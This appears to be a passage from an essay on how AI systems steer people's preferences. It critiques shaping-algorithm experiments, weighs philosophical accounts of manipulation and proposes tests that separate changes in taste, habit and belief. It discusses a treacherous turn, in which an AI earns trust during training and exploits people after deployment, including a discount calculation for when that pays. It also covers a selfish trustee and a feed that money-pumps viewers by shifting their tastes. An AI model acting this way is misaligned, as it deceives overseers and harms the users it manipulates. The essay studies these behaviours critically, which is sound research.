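Researchers could run a shaper and a copy without the shaping term on similar groups of people, then compare where the two groups end up. In the feed example, the copy leaves the content at 0, LOLA moves it to 0.5, and a shaper that accounts for every later update moves it to 1. These differences measure how much of the steering comes from the system's pursuit of its own reward, which is most of what the criteria of incentive and intent are meant to identify.

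But the number measures how much the AI steers the learner, not whether the steering is manipulative. In the feed example, LOLA's shaping term is 0.5 whether $y$ is a taste, a habit or a belief.

The essay also misreads its main evidence about people. In the two-square task, the adversary lost no reward of its own by "burning" the other square's rewards, and its score had no term for secrecy, so any concealment was a side effect. The essay instead describes the adversary as giving up its own reward to hide what it was doing.

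Its most ambitious claim concerns the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well during training and turns against people once it is deployed. The essay suggests modelling this as one long strategy that builds a naive partner's trust and then exploits it. Whether such a plan pays depends partly on how much the AI values later rewards. Suppose good behaviour costs it 1 point a round for ten rounds, and exploitation then brings 3 points a round for ten more. The plan pays if

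$$3\gamma^{10}>1,$$

which requires a discount factor $\gamma$ above about 0.90.

Several experiments have produced this pattern, including those with M-FOS and the selfish trustee. The trustee's strategy counts as manipulation on the trickery account if investors came to expect repayments that never arrived. The essay attributes the pattern to the extra term in Advantage Alignment, but that term works against the pattern because it favours moves that are good for Bob when Alice has done well so far.

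The selfish trustee also differs from an AI that makes a treacherous turn, because it exploited its partners during training too. Anyone who watched a full simulated game would have seen this. For the game to model a treacherous turn, the developers would have to be the learners, giving the AI more access after each good test result, and the AI would have to value what happens after deployment. The AI would also have to work out that betrayal would benefit it before ever trying it. The shaping algorithms in these experiments learned that from repeated practice, so they are a poor model of an AI that gets only one chance.

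### Teachers and fair incentives use the same method

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that influencing preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They point out that societies shape preferences on purpose, and cite Aristotle's view that moral education should train desire through habit. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about a program that chooses the order of maths exercises. The program is meant to change what students believe, so it would be useless without an incentive to influence them, and a person can reasonably ask for that influence.

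The fair and selfish trustees came from the same training method, which supports this view. If a tutor and an extortioner can both use a method, then using it cannot be enough to make an influence wrong. But a particular use can still be wrong because of its goal, its means or the lack of consent. A use can also have a good goal and questionable means. For example, the robot that taught people to steer a mechanical arm aimed to give them an accurate belief about the arm, but did so partly by exaggerating its drift. A student who agreed in advance to exaggerated practice, without knowing when it would happen, would have little to complain about, but one who thought they were seeing the arm's true behaviour would have more.

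### What the formal structure leaves out

In their later work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues argue that mathematical structure alone does not determine which influence is acceptable. They compare Bob, whom an AI turns into a conspiracy theorist, with Diana, whom an AI trainer can nudge to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her phone. Diana objects to the nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again.

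The two stories have the same states, actions, rewards and transitions, yet many people would side with the original Bob and the energetic Diana. An AI following a rule that considers only this structure would have to act the same way in both stories, so by those judgements it would be wrong in one. Some people would side with tired Diana because they think she has a right to be left alone, and that disagreement is not about the mathematics either.

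The argument is convincing for models that contain only a person's current scores and how they change, but a richer model could separate some of the cases. Kanwal and Tran, for instance, represent preferences and beliefs as separate variables, which would distinguish the viewer's changed taste from the viewer's corrected estimate. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) emphasises meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. If Diana had signed up for the trainer because she wanted to become someone who exercises, a model could include that fact, which would not be true of Bob.

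But someone still has to decide which variable is a belief and how much a meta-preference should count. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that preventing bad shifts in people's values would require an account of which changes are legitimate. Shaping algorithms can help test whether a system is steering someone, but they can't supply that account.

### Two defences of steering

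A company cannot excuse manipulation by replying that every interaction shapes the people in it. Some influence is unavoidable, since a feed has to show something, and a doctor who describes an operation has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into each other. Jones still has no excuse when he takes advantage of this to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes, making the rival late for his interview.

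The same distinction applies to the feed example. A company that ignored its effect on the viewer's taste would leave the content at 0, and one that pursued the effect would move it to 1. Both would influence the viewer, but only the second would choose the content for its effect on their taste. Deliberate influence isn't always wrong, as teaching shows, but the company can't justify it only by saying that some influence is unavoidable.

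A system trained on engagement may not aim to manipulate anyone, because training keeps whatever behavior raised its score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to handle this case, including attributing the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it. Holding designers responsible seems reasonable when their company can measure the effect and chooses not to.

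Another defence is that nobody can be wronged by a process in which they improve at every step by their own standards. When the content jumps to 1, the viewer's satisfaction rises from −0.5 to −0.125 to −0.03 as their taste adapts, and nobody forces these updates.

However, a series of improvements can leave someone worse off. This happened to Bob because Alice kept changing the situation between his updates. When tastes can change, a company can even charge a viewer for changes that return them to where they started. Suppose a free week of content 1 moves the viewer's taste to 1. When the feed goes back to content 0, having content 1 again is worth 0.5 points to the viewer, so they are willing to pay the equivalent of 0.4 for it. Free samples of content 0 then move their taste back, and the company sells them content 0 for another 0.4. Each purchase gains the viewer 0.1 according to their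 taste at the time, but they end up with their original taste and content and 0.8 fewer points.

A learner who ends up better off may still have a complaint. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit a person's ability to respond to reasons for their own ends. Shaping fits this description because the shaper depends on the learner's efforts to improve. On Renzo's view, those efforts are part of how manipulation works, so they don't show that the learner wasn't manipulated. He also requires that the person fall short of acting on the reasons they really have, which is hard to judge when their tastes have changed. Sophie Gibert argues more narrowly that manipulation is wrong only if it infringes some independent right. To have a complaint on her view, a viewer who improved at every step would have to name that right, such as a right not to be deceived about what the feed is for.

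### How to detect a change in preference

Suppose viewers watched late-night videos on three nights in ten before the steering and on six afterwards. That increase fits a new taste, a new habit or a new belief, so researchers would need tests that separate them:

| Test, before and after the steering | Habit changed | Belief changed | Taste changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan tomorrow evening, with the phone out of reach | Little or no shift | Shift | Shift |
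| Estimate how highly other viewers rate tonight's videos | No shift | Shift | No shift |
| Rate a fixed set of videos after watching each in full | No shift | Little or no shift | Shift |

The last test is the most informative because people who have just watched a whole video do not have to guess what it contains. Asking them how much sleep or money they would give up for each video would guard against a change in how they use the rating scale.

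The study also needs a randomly assigned comparison group, like the users with the frank chatbot in the earlier example, and the result depends on what that group sees. Carroll and colleagues note in their paper on manipulation that "no recommender" might mean a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's service or no service. Repeating the tests a few months after the steering ends would show whether the change lasts.

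A shift in ratings could still reflect a discovery about one's tastes rather than a change in them. Someone who had never seen a documentary may find that they had a taste for documentaries all along. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes such learning from genuine changes in values. Letting everyone sample each kind of video before the first ratings would reduce the problem but not remove it, since some tastes take longer to discover.

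Measuring preferences can also change them. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that the preferences people express depend on whether they choose, rate or price the options, and on the wording and order of the questions. They also describe experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it. Researchers could therefore use several methods, and test some participants only at the end to see whether the first round of questions affected the others' answers.

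Many current studies measure something narrower. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user, and measures its effects by shifts in belief. Measuring belief is sensible for a short conversation, but it could miss a new taste or habit.

Asking people whether a system influenced them is less reliable, because they may not understand how the system works and the question itself can prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking about meta-preferences instead, such as how much time someone wants to spend on Facebook next month, and asking later whether they approve of any change.

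Researchers need to ask people what they want early on as well as at the end. Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how much a person would regret the whole course of events, judged by their final preferences. But the viewer whose taste has moved to 1 would report no regret, and neither would Bob once he believed the conspiracy theories. If a viewer asks in January for help getting more sleep, and says in June that they are happy staying up, researchers should report both answers. The January answer has the advantage of predating the steering, unless the viewer had already been using the feed for years.
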